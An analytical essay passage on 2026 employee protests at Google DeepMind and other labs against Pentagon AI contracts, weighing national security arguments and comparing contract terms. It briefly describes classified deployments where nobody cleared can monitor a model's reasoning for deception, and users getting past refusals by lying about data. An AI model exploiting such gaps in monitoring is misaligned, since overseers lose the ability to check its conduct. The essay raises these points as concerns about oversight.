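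Not everyone who signed fully agreed with the demand. Turner did not think a ban on classified contracts was the right red line, but he signed because he thought it was better than having none. The number of signatures therefore measures how many people wanted Google to refuse this deal, and probably overstates how many opposed classified work in principle.

The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, from DeepMind, Google's cloud business and other divisions. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan the total was around a thousand. By then Google had signed the contract, so the later signatories were protesting a decision it had already made.

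The early signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Most signatories worked with Google's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They wrote that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses. About two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

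By early March, nearly 700 Google employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which demanded only Anthropic's two red lines. The April letter made a much stronger demand and soon had a similar number of signatures. This suggests that the objectors had not become more resigned to a deal over those two months, although it is unclear how many people signed both letters.

Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that Monday, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Several outlets wrote that the deal came a day after the letter, probably because Google confirmed it on Tuesday. AFP had reported the letter hours before the signing, but by then the two sides must have settled most or all of the terms, so the letter could at most have made Google stop at the last moment.

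The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and includes language on surveillance and autonomous weapons that legal experts consider unenforceable.

### How staff learned of the deal

Google did not tell its employees that it had signed the deal. They found out from news stories that colleagues passed around in group chats, according to Transformer. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal.

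Google came closest to announcing the deal in a note by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, which appeared in the middle of a routine internal newsletter that Monday. Walker wrote that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but did not mention a contract.

On Tuesday, Walker responded to the opposition in a memo. He argued that democracies would get more out of responsible technology if Google kept working with governments, including on national security, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" for a long time, but still did not directly confirm that the contract existed.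 That day, however, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon.

"We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to prevent appeals to consensus like Walker's. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google could present the same terms as normal in the industry. The consensus did not include Anthropic, which had refused them. Google spokesperson Jenn Crider cited a second consensus, that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google could therefore say it agreed with the petitioners' red lines, but its contract gave it no way to hold the Pentagon to them.

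Managers also reassured staff that Google was only providing access to its commercial models through an API, meaning that it was not building anything especially for the military. An API is the standard way for customers' software to send requests to a model. Turner objects that "API" wrongly suggests that Google can check those requests for misuse. He guesses that the models for classified work run inside the Pentagon's own network, as is normal for such work.

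Some DeepMind researchers criticized the deal publicly under their own names while they still worked there. Turner called it "Shameful". Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, wrote that the contract's "meaningless weasel words" insulted its readers. He said he was "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. Pichai and Dean said nothing about the contract at the time, though both posted that day celebrating the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate.

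According to the anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan, many staff had still not heard of the deal a week later, and some did not know about the letter either. The researcher thought the remaining leverage might at least get leadership to commit to more transparency. People can't object to a contract they haven't heard of, so Google's silence is one reason not to count everyone who didn't sign the letter as a supporter of the deal.

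### The drone-swarm contest

Earlier that year, on 11 February, Google had told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest, even though its submission had been successful. The contest was to develop technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The system would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones.

Google officially attributed the decision to a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If ethics was the real reason, Google may not have wanted to say so to a customer that remembered Maven.

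Employees' protests that spring can't have caused the withdrawal, because Google pulled out two weeks before the petition to Dean. But the withdrawal shows that Google's review process could stop a project, at some loss to the company, a year after Google deleted its weapons pledge. Even Turner concedes that the review has real power over at least some projects.

In this case the ethics reviewers had a definite military use to judge from the start, because the contest was for software to command drones. When Google sells access to Gemini for any lawful purpose, the reviewers know only that a customer is buying a general-purpose model. Turner points out that they can't weigh benefits against harms without knowing the uses, and that nobody in the government is going to call Google to say it used Gemini in a bombing. The Pentagon could conceivably use Gemini for something close to the project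 Google refused, and the reviewers might never hear about it.

### The resignations

Turner left DeepMind in June because Google had accepted a contract with no binding limits and because, in his view, its leaders had abandoned their public commitments. He had suspected since February that he might have to leave, and thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the contract. He did not oppose all defense work, and his proposal would have allowed missile defense, logistics and most intelligence analysis. He had no job to go to and says he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

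In July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer. Mayrhofer was a director responsible for the security of the Android platform. He worked outside DeepMind and was more senior than most of the people who objected publicly. He said that "Management has lost its moral compass", but Turner reports little else about his reasons.

Turner also argued that others should consider leaving. Dean, Hassabis and Shane Legg had promised in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He thought they could honestly explain how staying was consistent with that pledge, say that they no longer held it, or quit. The pledge does not clearly require anyone to resign, because it covers a narrow class of weapons and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in one. Turner replies that Google signed away its ability to find out,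 and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is a good argument for asking the signatories to explain themselves, even if they were not obliged to resign.

People who stay often say they can steer the company from inside. Turner thinks the contract disproves this, because it contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns. The drone-swarm withdrawal is some evidence against him, since somebody inside Google had to conduct that review. But the withdrawal was a much smaller decision, and Google still signed the larger deal.

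Dean did leave in August to found a startup with several other leading Google researchers. In a note added to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner welcomed his departure as honoring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, and that its members wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Nolan reported that the news broke minutes after Google told employees that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Neither move is good evidence of protest against military work.

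Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October with a much broader objection. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and vacation time (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

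Liguori did not want to help kill people or build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In a letter to colleagues, she also wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive effect on society, and that racing to deploy AI agents in the present circumstances was "a terrible idea". Turner might have stayed under a contract with firm limits. Liguori probably would not have accepted any contract with the US or Israeli military, and her letter suggests that dropping those contracts would not have removed all her doubts.

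Kirsch also left that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" to use AI safely in military and classified settings, or to develop superintelligence safely. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report at length. Kirsch's objection is closer to Turner's than to Liguori's, because better governance could in principle resolve it. It also connects military work to a common worry in the AI safety community, because a company that can't supervise its models on a classified network may be poorly prepared to supervise more powerful ones.

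The BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts or were leaving. One unnamed current employee said that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the company's changed ethics had left. Another expected younger recruits to replace them, in what could be "a changing of the guard". The BBC did not say how many people had left. Some AI researchers were also quitting that autumn because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, so not every departure from DeepMind was necessarily a protest against its military contracts.

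Employees' contracts are one reason the number is so uncertain. Liguori said hers barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues felt watched and feared for their careers. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that after Liguori went public, the company began considering amending the lifelong clauses, including those in existing contracts. If it does, her resignation will have given her former colleagues more freedom to speak, but it will not have changed the military work she left over.

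### The union drive in London

Before she resigned, Liguori had helped the campaign for a union at DeepMind in London. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). That figure does not measure support among other staff. Google refused recognition, and mediated talks followed. The organizers felt ignored, while Google says it acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).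 The ballot would cover about 1,000 staff, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. The organizers want Google to leave its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries and to give employees a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armies automate killing. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind believes a union may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If that is correct, winning the ballot would not by itself give them the right to refuse military work. At the start of December the ballot had not taken place, and no date for it was public.

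## National security arguments that persuaded safety-minded staff

Some of the best-known arguments for working with the military come from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue that democracies must be first to build the most powerful AI, that suppliers gain influence over how governments use it, and that a less careful company will take any contract a careful one refuses. An employee can accept one of these arguments without the others, and they have quite different implications for the red lines.

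### Why democracies should lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, as early as 2027. Superintelligence, or AI far smarter than any human, would follow soon after. Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind that date, but the argument about national security does not need it to be exactly right. Aschenbrenner sets that argument out in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, which rests on four premises:

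1. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American labs' algorithms.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.
4. Democracies will have time to make superintelligence safe only if they are well ahead.

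He concludes that the United States must win, and that American labs have "a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military".

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years, so even a short lead could give a country a similar military advantage. That lead might also let the country find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines.

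The fourth premise makes this an argument about safety as well as power. With a two-year lead, the United States could delay for six months to check that its AI was under control, or move computing power from making the AI smarter to making it safer, but a two-month lead would allow neither. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty would help, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Someone who fears losing control of AI can therefore want the American labs to stay far ahead.

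The argument is weakest where it moves from these premises to the labs' duty. The premises concern who builds superintelligence first, and selling the Pentagon a chatbot for paperwork has little effect on that. Aschenbrenner does argue for cooperation on the grounds that no private company can keep Chinese spies out without help from American intelligence agencies. But a lab could accept that help and still refuse to sell software for choosing targets.

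Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* connected the race to military work more directly. He published the essay in October 2024, a month before Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir. He saw no strong reason to think AI would naturally favor democracy, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at the best response was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported it. Adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

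Amodei thought the plan, if it worked, might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democratic predominance that followed the Cold War. He wrote that it would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. The plan includes military superiority, so an employee who accepts the plan has a reason to help the armed forces as well as to build better models.

### Tegmark's objection to the race

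Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thought AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He called the competition a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose as soon as either built AGI.

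Tegmark and Aschenbrenner agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster. Aschenbrenner hopes to use a lead in the AI race to prevent one, but Tegmark thinks researchers are highly unlikely to find a solution in time if the companies keep scaling up. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought much of the disagreement was about whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. The commenter guessed that Amodei considers lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Such a difference in estimates would explain how two people who both take catastrophe seriously can disagree about racing.

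Tegmark proposes instead that each country set safety standards and freely use "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, while holding back AGI until its makers can show that it is controllable. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their own technology. His argument therefore gives an employee little reason to oppose selling an existing model to the Pentagon, but a much stronger reason to object to the lab's main work of building more powerful models for everyone.

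In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing even if AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, because rivals would then have a reason to start a war to prevent it. They grant that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they think China's choice depends partly on what the United States does. This is a problem for the entente, which mostly takes the other side's ambition as given.

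### Deterrence instead of dominance

A third view is that AI is a military matter but that states should not try to pull decisively ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals, who might disrupt a model's training with a cyberattack or bomb the data center. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If this is right, the commanding lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want would be dangerous to pursue, because a rival would have strong reason to strike before the lead became permanent.

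"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that adopting AI-enabled weapons is "increasingly essential" to military strength, and that companies can't end the AI race by pausing voluntarily or trying to keep governments out. Wang had a commercial interest in this view, since he ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI. But an employee could accept it and support defense work without wanting the United States to dominate other countries.

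*Superintelligence Strategy* offers little guidance on what a contract should allow, because its theory of deterrence is about threats between states. China's willingness to sabotage an American data center does not depend on whether the Pentagon may use Claude to analyze Americans' browsing records. Amodei's second essay is more useful on contract terms.

### Limits on democratic governments

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic supplies intelligence and defense agencies in order to resist autocracies. He also wrote much more than he had in 2024 about what those agencies might do at home. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including Anthropic, further down.

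Amodei argues that a government that wants to turn its army or spies on its own citizens normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some will refuse. With AI, it would need far fewer people, so it could get around that safeguard. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to command an army of drones.

He therefore proposed that democracies use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Applied to four uses that worried him, the rule gave two kinds of answer:

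| Use of powerful AI | Amodei's position on democracies |
|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Entirely illegitimate |
| Mass propaganda | Entirely illegitimate |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Legitimate for defense, but only with great caution and safeguards |
| Strategic decision-making | Legitimate for defense, but open to abuse |

He did not think existing law was enough. He wrote that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that people were protected in the past because nobody could listen to all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

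Aschenbrenner trusted American institutions more. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the government must take charge of superintelligence "regardless of the Administration", because a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the state. He relies on courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also warns that a dictator's robot soldiers would be perfectly obedient. If an American president's robot soldiers were too, the generals' refusal would matter much less. His argument against leaving superintelligence to a company is good, but it doesn't show that the present safeguards on government would survive.

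Turner objects to how executives used the democratic-lead argument, as when Hassabis defended Google's new principles by saying that democratic values were under threat. In a heading in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he replies that a company can help democracies compete with China and still refuse some of what Trump demands. He seems right, because the premises about China, even if all true, show only that a democracy needs capable AI for its defense. The Pentagon's position also depends on the premise that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. That premise would be just as strong if China had no AI.

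### The seat at the table

Supplying the government might also give a lab influence over how officials use AI. The argument is roughly that the government will use advanced AI whatever any one lab does, that officials understand the technology less well than its makers, and that they are more likely to listen to a supplier than to a critic. A lab that cares about safety should therefore become a supplier. Hubinger relied on the first premise when he defended the Palantir deal.

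Aschenbrenner provides some of the best support for advising the Pentagon. He thinks a government project to build superintelligence is inevitable, and that it would be better to start early because officials will need a couple of years to prepare. But he calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and he expects the labs to become something like defense contractors, with the government in command. An employee therefore can't easily cite him in favor of a company's right to refuse the Pentagon.

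The events of 2026 give the argument mixed support, because suppliers had some influence over contract terms but almost none over what the military did afterward. Being a supplier let Anthropic write limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude into its terms, but when it insisted on keeping two of them, the government tried to drive it out of defense work. OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance within days of announcing its deal, but Altman told staff that they would have no say over operations.

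Defense work also gives a lab little influence if the Pentagon knows that the lab will never quit. The lab can still offer advice, but it has nothing to bargain with. Employees who support the work for the sake of influence therefore have a reason to want their company to be willing to quit, even though quitting would end that influence.

Turner also warns that a classified deployment may lack people able to monitor the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Few of those researchers have the clearance to read it on a classified network. The worry is realistic, because the military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt that Anthropic could not read.

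This objection should trouble safety-minded staff in particular, because a model misbehaving where nobody qualified is watching is the kind of failure they joined the lab to prevent. It applies even to those who care only about catastrophic risk and see the question of which wars the Pentagon fights as a separate problem. OpenAI's plan to run its own safety controls is a partial answer, and getting security clearances for safety researchers would be a better one. Without some arrangement of that kind, the lab would have a say in defense work, but its staff with the most relevant expertise would not be involved.

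### If one lab refuses

According to the replacement argument, a careful lab does less harm by supplying the Pentagon with a model than by refusing, because the Pentagon will otherwise get one from a less careful supplier. Some OpenAI employees reasoned this way about Grok.

The argument depends on how likely a careless rival is to replace a careful lab that refuses defense work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful lab's model would cause 4 units of harm when used under its limits, and the rival's would cause 10. If the chance of replacement is 90 percent, refusing leads to an expected 9 units of harm, so the lab should supply its model. If the chance is 30 percent, refusing leads to an expected 3 units, so the lab should refuse. The two choices are equal at 40 percent, though counting the benefits of defense work would lower that threshold.

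Now suppose the Pentagon will sign only if the careful lab drops most of its limits, which raises the harm from its own model to 9. Supplying the model is then the better choice only if the chance of replacement is above 90 percent. Each concession weakens the argument, and a lab that accepts the same terms as its careless rival and removes the same safeguards can no longer use it.

The calculation also assumes that the careful lab keeps the careless one out, but the Pentagon chose to offer both ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, and by May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for classified networks. OpenAI's participation may have reduced how often soldiers use Grok, but it did not stop the Pentagon from offering it.

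#### When joint refusal works

The discussion so far has treated the chance of replacement as fixed, but it depends on what the other labs decide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the logic of racing between countries with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The same payoffs fit two labs deciding whether to accept a contract without red lines. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, and higher is better.

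| | Lab B refuses | Lab B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A accepts** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A does better by accepting either way, and so does B. Both therefore accept and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refusing. Telling each other that they would prefer to refuse does not help, because each would still gain by accepting. To both refuse, they would need a binding commitment or a law that applied to both.

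But suppose the labs care more about keeping the red lines than about winning business from each other. Accepting alone might then be worth only 2 to them, the same as when both accept. A should refuse if it expects B to refuse, since 3 is better than 2, and accept if it expects B to accept. If p is the probability that B refuses, refusing is worth 3p to A and accepting is worth 2, so A should refuse when p is above two-thirds. Here reliable information can be enough, and "We Will Not Be Divided" was an attempt to provide it.

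Many of the signatories probably saw the choice the second way. Their executives, who had to consider revenue and government relations, may have been closer to the first view. That would explain why the companies did not stay united despite hundreds of signatures.

A joint refusal also needs enough of the capable suppliers to take part. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander supported Anthropic's stand and suggested that the Pentagon replace Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google, or with Grok if those companies also refused. He understood that Grok was already on classified systems but that officials wanted something better. If so, the three strongest labs could have made the Pentagon choose between a weaker model and a contract with limits, but could not have denied it AI altogether.

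How much a refusal by the labs matters depends on the task. Any army can run an open-weight model to turn speech into commands, as the Pentagon did in its drone swarm trial, so that use would hardly be affected even if every frontier lab refused. Finding patterns in data on millions of people is harder, and the best models may be difficult to replace for that work. In the 2024 argument over the Palantir deal, one commenter expected the government to build its own model if the labs refused, while another thought bureaucracy could delay military AI by two years or more. Even a delay could be valuable if Congress used it to write rules.

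Anthropic refused alone in 2026, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, so the prediction that someone else would supply the Pentagon was correct. It is less clear whether Anthropic's refusal led to worse terms for the Pentagon or for the public. OpenAI won explicit language on surveillance, possibly because the dispute had drawn so much attention to the issue, while Google accepted language that legal experts consider unenforceable.

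### Accepting intelligence work but not every use

Many people who accepted intelligence work also defended limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026. Amodei did both, and Turner's proposed contract terms would have allowed most intelligence analysis. Whether the two positions are consistent depends on which argument led them to accept the work.

The limit on domestic surveillance fits the democratic-lead argument well. On this argument, democracies should be ahead because they don't control their people as dictatorships do. A government that used AI to track its citizens' loyalties would destroy the difference that justified helping it. A lab can therefore consistently help an agency read a foreign army's messages while refusing to help it compile files on Americans.

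Limiting protection from mass surveillance to Americans is harder to justify. French and British citizens have the same interest in not living under it, and the entente is supposed to be a coalition of democracies. Amodei wants intelligence services to disrupt autocracies from within, which requires some spying abroad, but this does not obviously justify bulk surveillance of people in allied countries. The DeepMind organizers who left foreigners out of their petition did so for tactical reasons, and the democratic-lead argument is not a better reason for the omission.

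When Amodei published his essay, The Decoder noted that some critics saw another tension in Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic can answer that its limits apply to Claude and that it does not control Palantir's other products. That is a fair answer about the contract, but a limit on one model may do little to restrain a partner.

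Someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still want democracies to lead in AI, but probably only for a time, since a democracy may need such weapons to defend itself if China builds reliable ones. Amodei accepts that they have legitimate uses, but he can still ask for rules to be in place before anyone uses them, so that control doesn't rest with too few people.

The replacement argument is much harder to reconcile with any red line. If a careful lab should supply intelligence software because a less careful lab otherwise will, the same reasoning applies to surveillance software. An employee who accepts the argument for intelligence but rejects it for surveillance has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a joint refusal has a real chance of preventing a few extreme uses. Another is that some things are wrong to do even if someone else will do them anyway. Both are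 reasonable, but accepting the second means giving up the replacement argument in the cases that matter most.

Even a consistent limit may be hard to enforce. Alexander argued that a Pentagon promise to obey the law meant little, because he did not trust the Pentagon to keep it, and that Anthropic could hardly sue over a breach it was forbidden to mention. His argument weakens the case for relying on contract terms, and also for supplying a government one distrusts.

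### Did the essays change anyone's mind?

There is better evidence that people at the labs used these arguments than that the essays persuaded them. Amodei's account of why Anthropic supplies the military is direct evidence of the chief executive's reasoning, or at least of how he wished to present it, but it is not evidence about the staff. Hubinger's defense of the Palantir deal cited neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner. The executives who defended OpenAI's work with Anduril also argued that democracies needed the best technology, but politicians and defense companies had been making that case for years.

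The essays probably did not cause the earliest policy changes, which came before them. OpenAI removed its military ban in January 2024, five months before *Situational Awareness* appeared. Anthropic announced its exceptions for intelligence agencies in June, four months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei may have held the same views earlier and discussed them with employees, but then the influence would have come from those conversations, and no public record of them exists.

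The closest thing to direct evidence of persuasion comes from Aschenbrenner himself. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the idea of a government superintelligence project surprised his San Francisco friends, but that most of them found it obvious once they considered it. He does not name or count them, and he has an interest in seeming persuasive. They were also agreeing with a prediction that the government would step in, and a person can expect that and still think a lab should not sell its models to the Pentagon now.

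Tegmark reported in 2024 that the entente was gaining support in the AI safety community. He later wrote that the community had increasingly split, and that one camp believed superintelligence was inevitable and its own side had better build it. He is a critic of that camp and gave no numbers. The argument seems to have been common by then, but his account doesn't show whether people adopted it after reading an essay or already believed it when they joined a lab.

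No lab employee is publicly known to have said that one of these texts changed their mind about defense work. Employees who already wanted to keep a well-paid job they found important would have had reason to welcome all of these texts.

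## What the remaining red lines say, and whether staff won them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human control, the two uses their employees most often asked them to rule out. But their terms with the Pentagon differ widely. OpenAI has a real but narrow ban on surveillance, Google has a statement of what its models "should not" do, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business by insisting on more. Staff pressure probably helped produce OpenAI's ban, but Google's staff pushed at least as hard and got less.

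### Three ways to limit a model's use

A company can restrict military use through the terms of the contract, through technical safeguards, or by controlling where the model runs.

How well a contract protects a red line depends on its wording and the remedy for a breach. Much of the reporting describes the labs' deals as Other Transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the government's main purchasing rules. Lawfare explains that the guardrails and dispute procedure in such an agreement are whatever the two sides write into it. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, replied that suppliers usually can't end a government contract because the government breached it. OpenAI may have negotiated a broader right, but it has not published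 one.

Technical safeguards act at the moment of use, so nobody has to go to court. The model can refuse a request, or a classifier, a separate program that looks for forbidden requests, can block it. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei called these methods "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" for military work, according to extracts in The Decoder. A model can't verify whether a human will review its output, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or how the customer got the data. A user can often get past a refusal by lying about the data. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to Claude and ChatGPT.

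OpenAI's agreement also restricts its model to the cloud, which lets the company keep updating its classifiers and keeps the model off drones and other equipment in the field. That restriction is OpenAI's main reason for saying that its technology can't power a fully autonomous weapon. But a model in the cloud can still rank targets for an officer to approve.

OpenAI says its cleared engineers and safety researchers will provide a further check. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that under the 27 February contract, the engineers are to help government staff use the system and may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. That puts them close enough to notice misuse, but they would have to report the same people they are there to help.

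If a limit relies on the contract alone, the company may not know how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Such a use would not necessarily have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines, since a person may have chosen the target.

### The terms compared

The table uses the excerpts OpenAI published, the parts of Google's contract that Transformer quoted, and a phrase from Anthropic's failed negotiation that Amodei quoted in his memo. It includes the two usage policies because they apply where a contract makes no exception. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's policy restricts only "unauthorized" monitoring, which may leave legal monitoring unrestricted.

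| Terms | Key words | What they bar | Who interprets them | Who can check | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy | "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" | Monitoring without authority, and developing weapons | OpenAI | OpenAI, on its own service | OpenAI can close the account |
| OpenAI's contract, 27 February 2026 | "unconstrained monitoring"; "independently direct" | Some monitoring of Americans' private information, and directing autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | Not public | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI says it can terminate |
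| OpenAI's contract as amended, 2 March 2026 | "shall not be intentionally used" | Also deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Not public | As before | As before |
| Google's contract, 27 April 2026 | "should not be used for" | Probably nothing that the law allows | The Pentagon, in practice | No public right for Google to check | No public remedy |
| Anthropic's proposed terms, 2026 | "analysis of bulk acquired data" | Mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Not public | Not Anthropic, which could not read the prompts | A contract claim, but no remote switch-off |
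| Meta's Llama 4 policy | "military, warfare" | Military use and espionage, except where Meta grants an exception | Meta | Nobody at Meta, once a customer downloads the model | Meta can sue if it finds out |

Anthropic's general policy also allows exceptions for government customers if the remaining safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, points out that Anthropic has no public procedure for disclosing which exceptions it has granted.

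#### "Should not" and "shall not"

Google and the Pentagon agreed that Google's AI "should not be used for" two purposes, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". They also described it as "not intended for" either purpose. According to Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, this wording "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", because "should not" only states what the parties think ought to happen. "Shall not" would have created a duty, and violating it would have been a breach of contract.

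Suppose the Pentagon used Gemini to profile everyone in a city. Google could complain that both sides had agreed this should not happen, but it would struggle to show the Pentagon had broken a promise. The words "not intended for" are no stronger, because they only describe the product's purpose. The phrase about appropriate oversight seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the advice against mass surveillance doesn't even cover surveillance with enough human supervision. Google could not settle the question itself, since the contract "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

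Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In Bullock's reading, Google apparently has to remove any safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. He added that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances.

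If he is right, the filters can't make up for the weak verb. When Gemini refuses a lawful request, the Pentagon can ask Google to change the setting. Google could insist only on refusing unlawful requests, which the law already forbids.

#### OpenAI's wording before and after the amendment

OpenAI's original contract used firmer verbs, but its restrictions depended on other rules. Under one clause, the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't require human control unless another rule already does. Bullock was surprised that so many people thought the published excerpts guaranteed something significantly different from "all lawful use".

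The Pentagon writes many of these rules itself. Amodei noted in his memo that Hegseth could change the policy on human control over weapons on his own authority. OpenAI says this wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful when the customer acts. OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended the contract to mean the law at the time of signing, according to *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. That intention would carry more weight if the contract stated it. The published weapons clause gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but cites it only for the testing a system needs before deployment.

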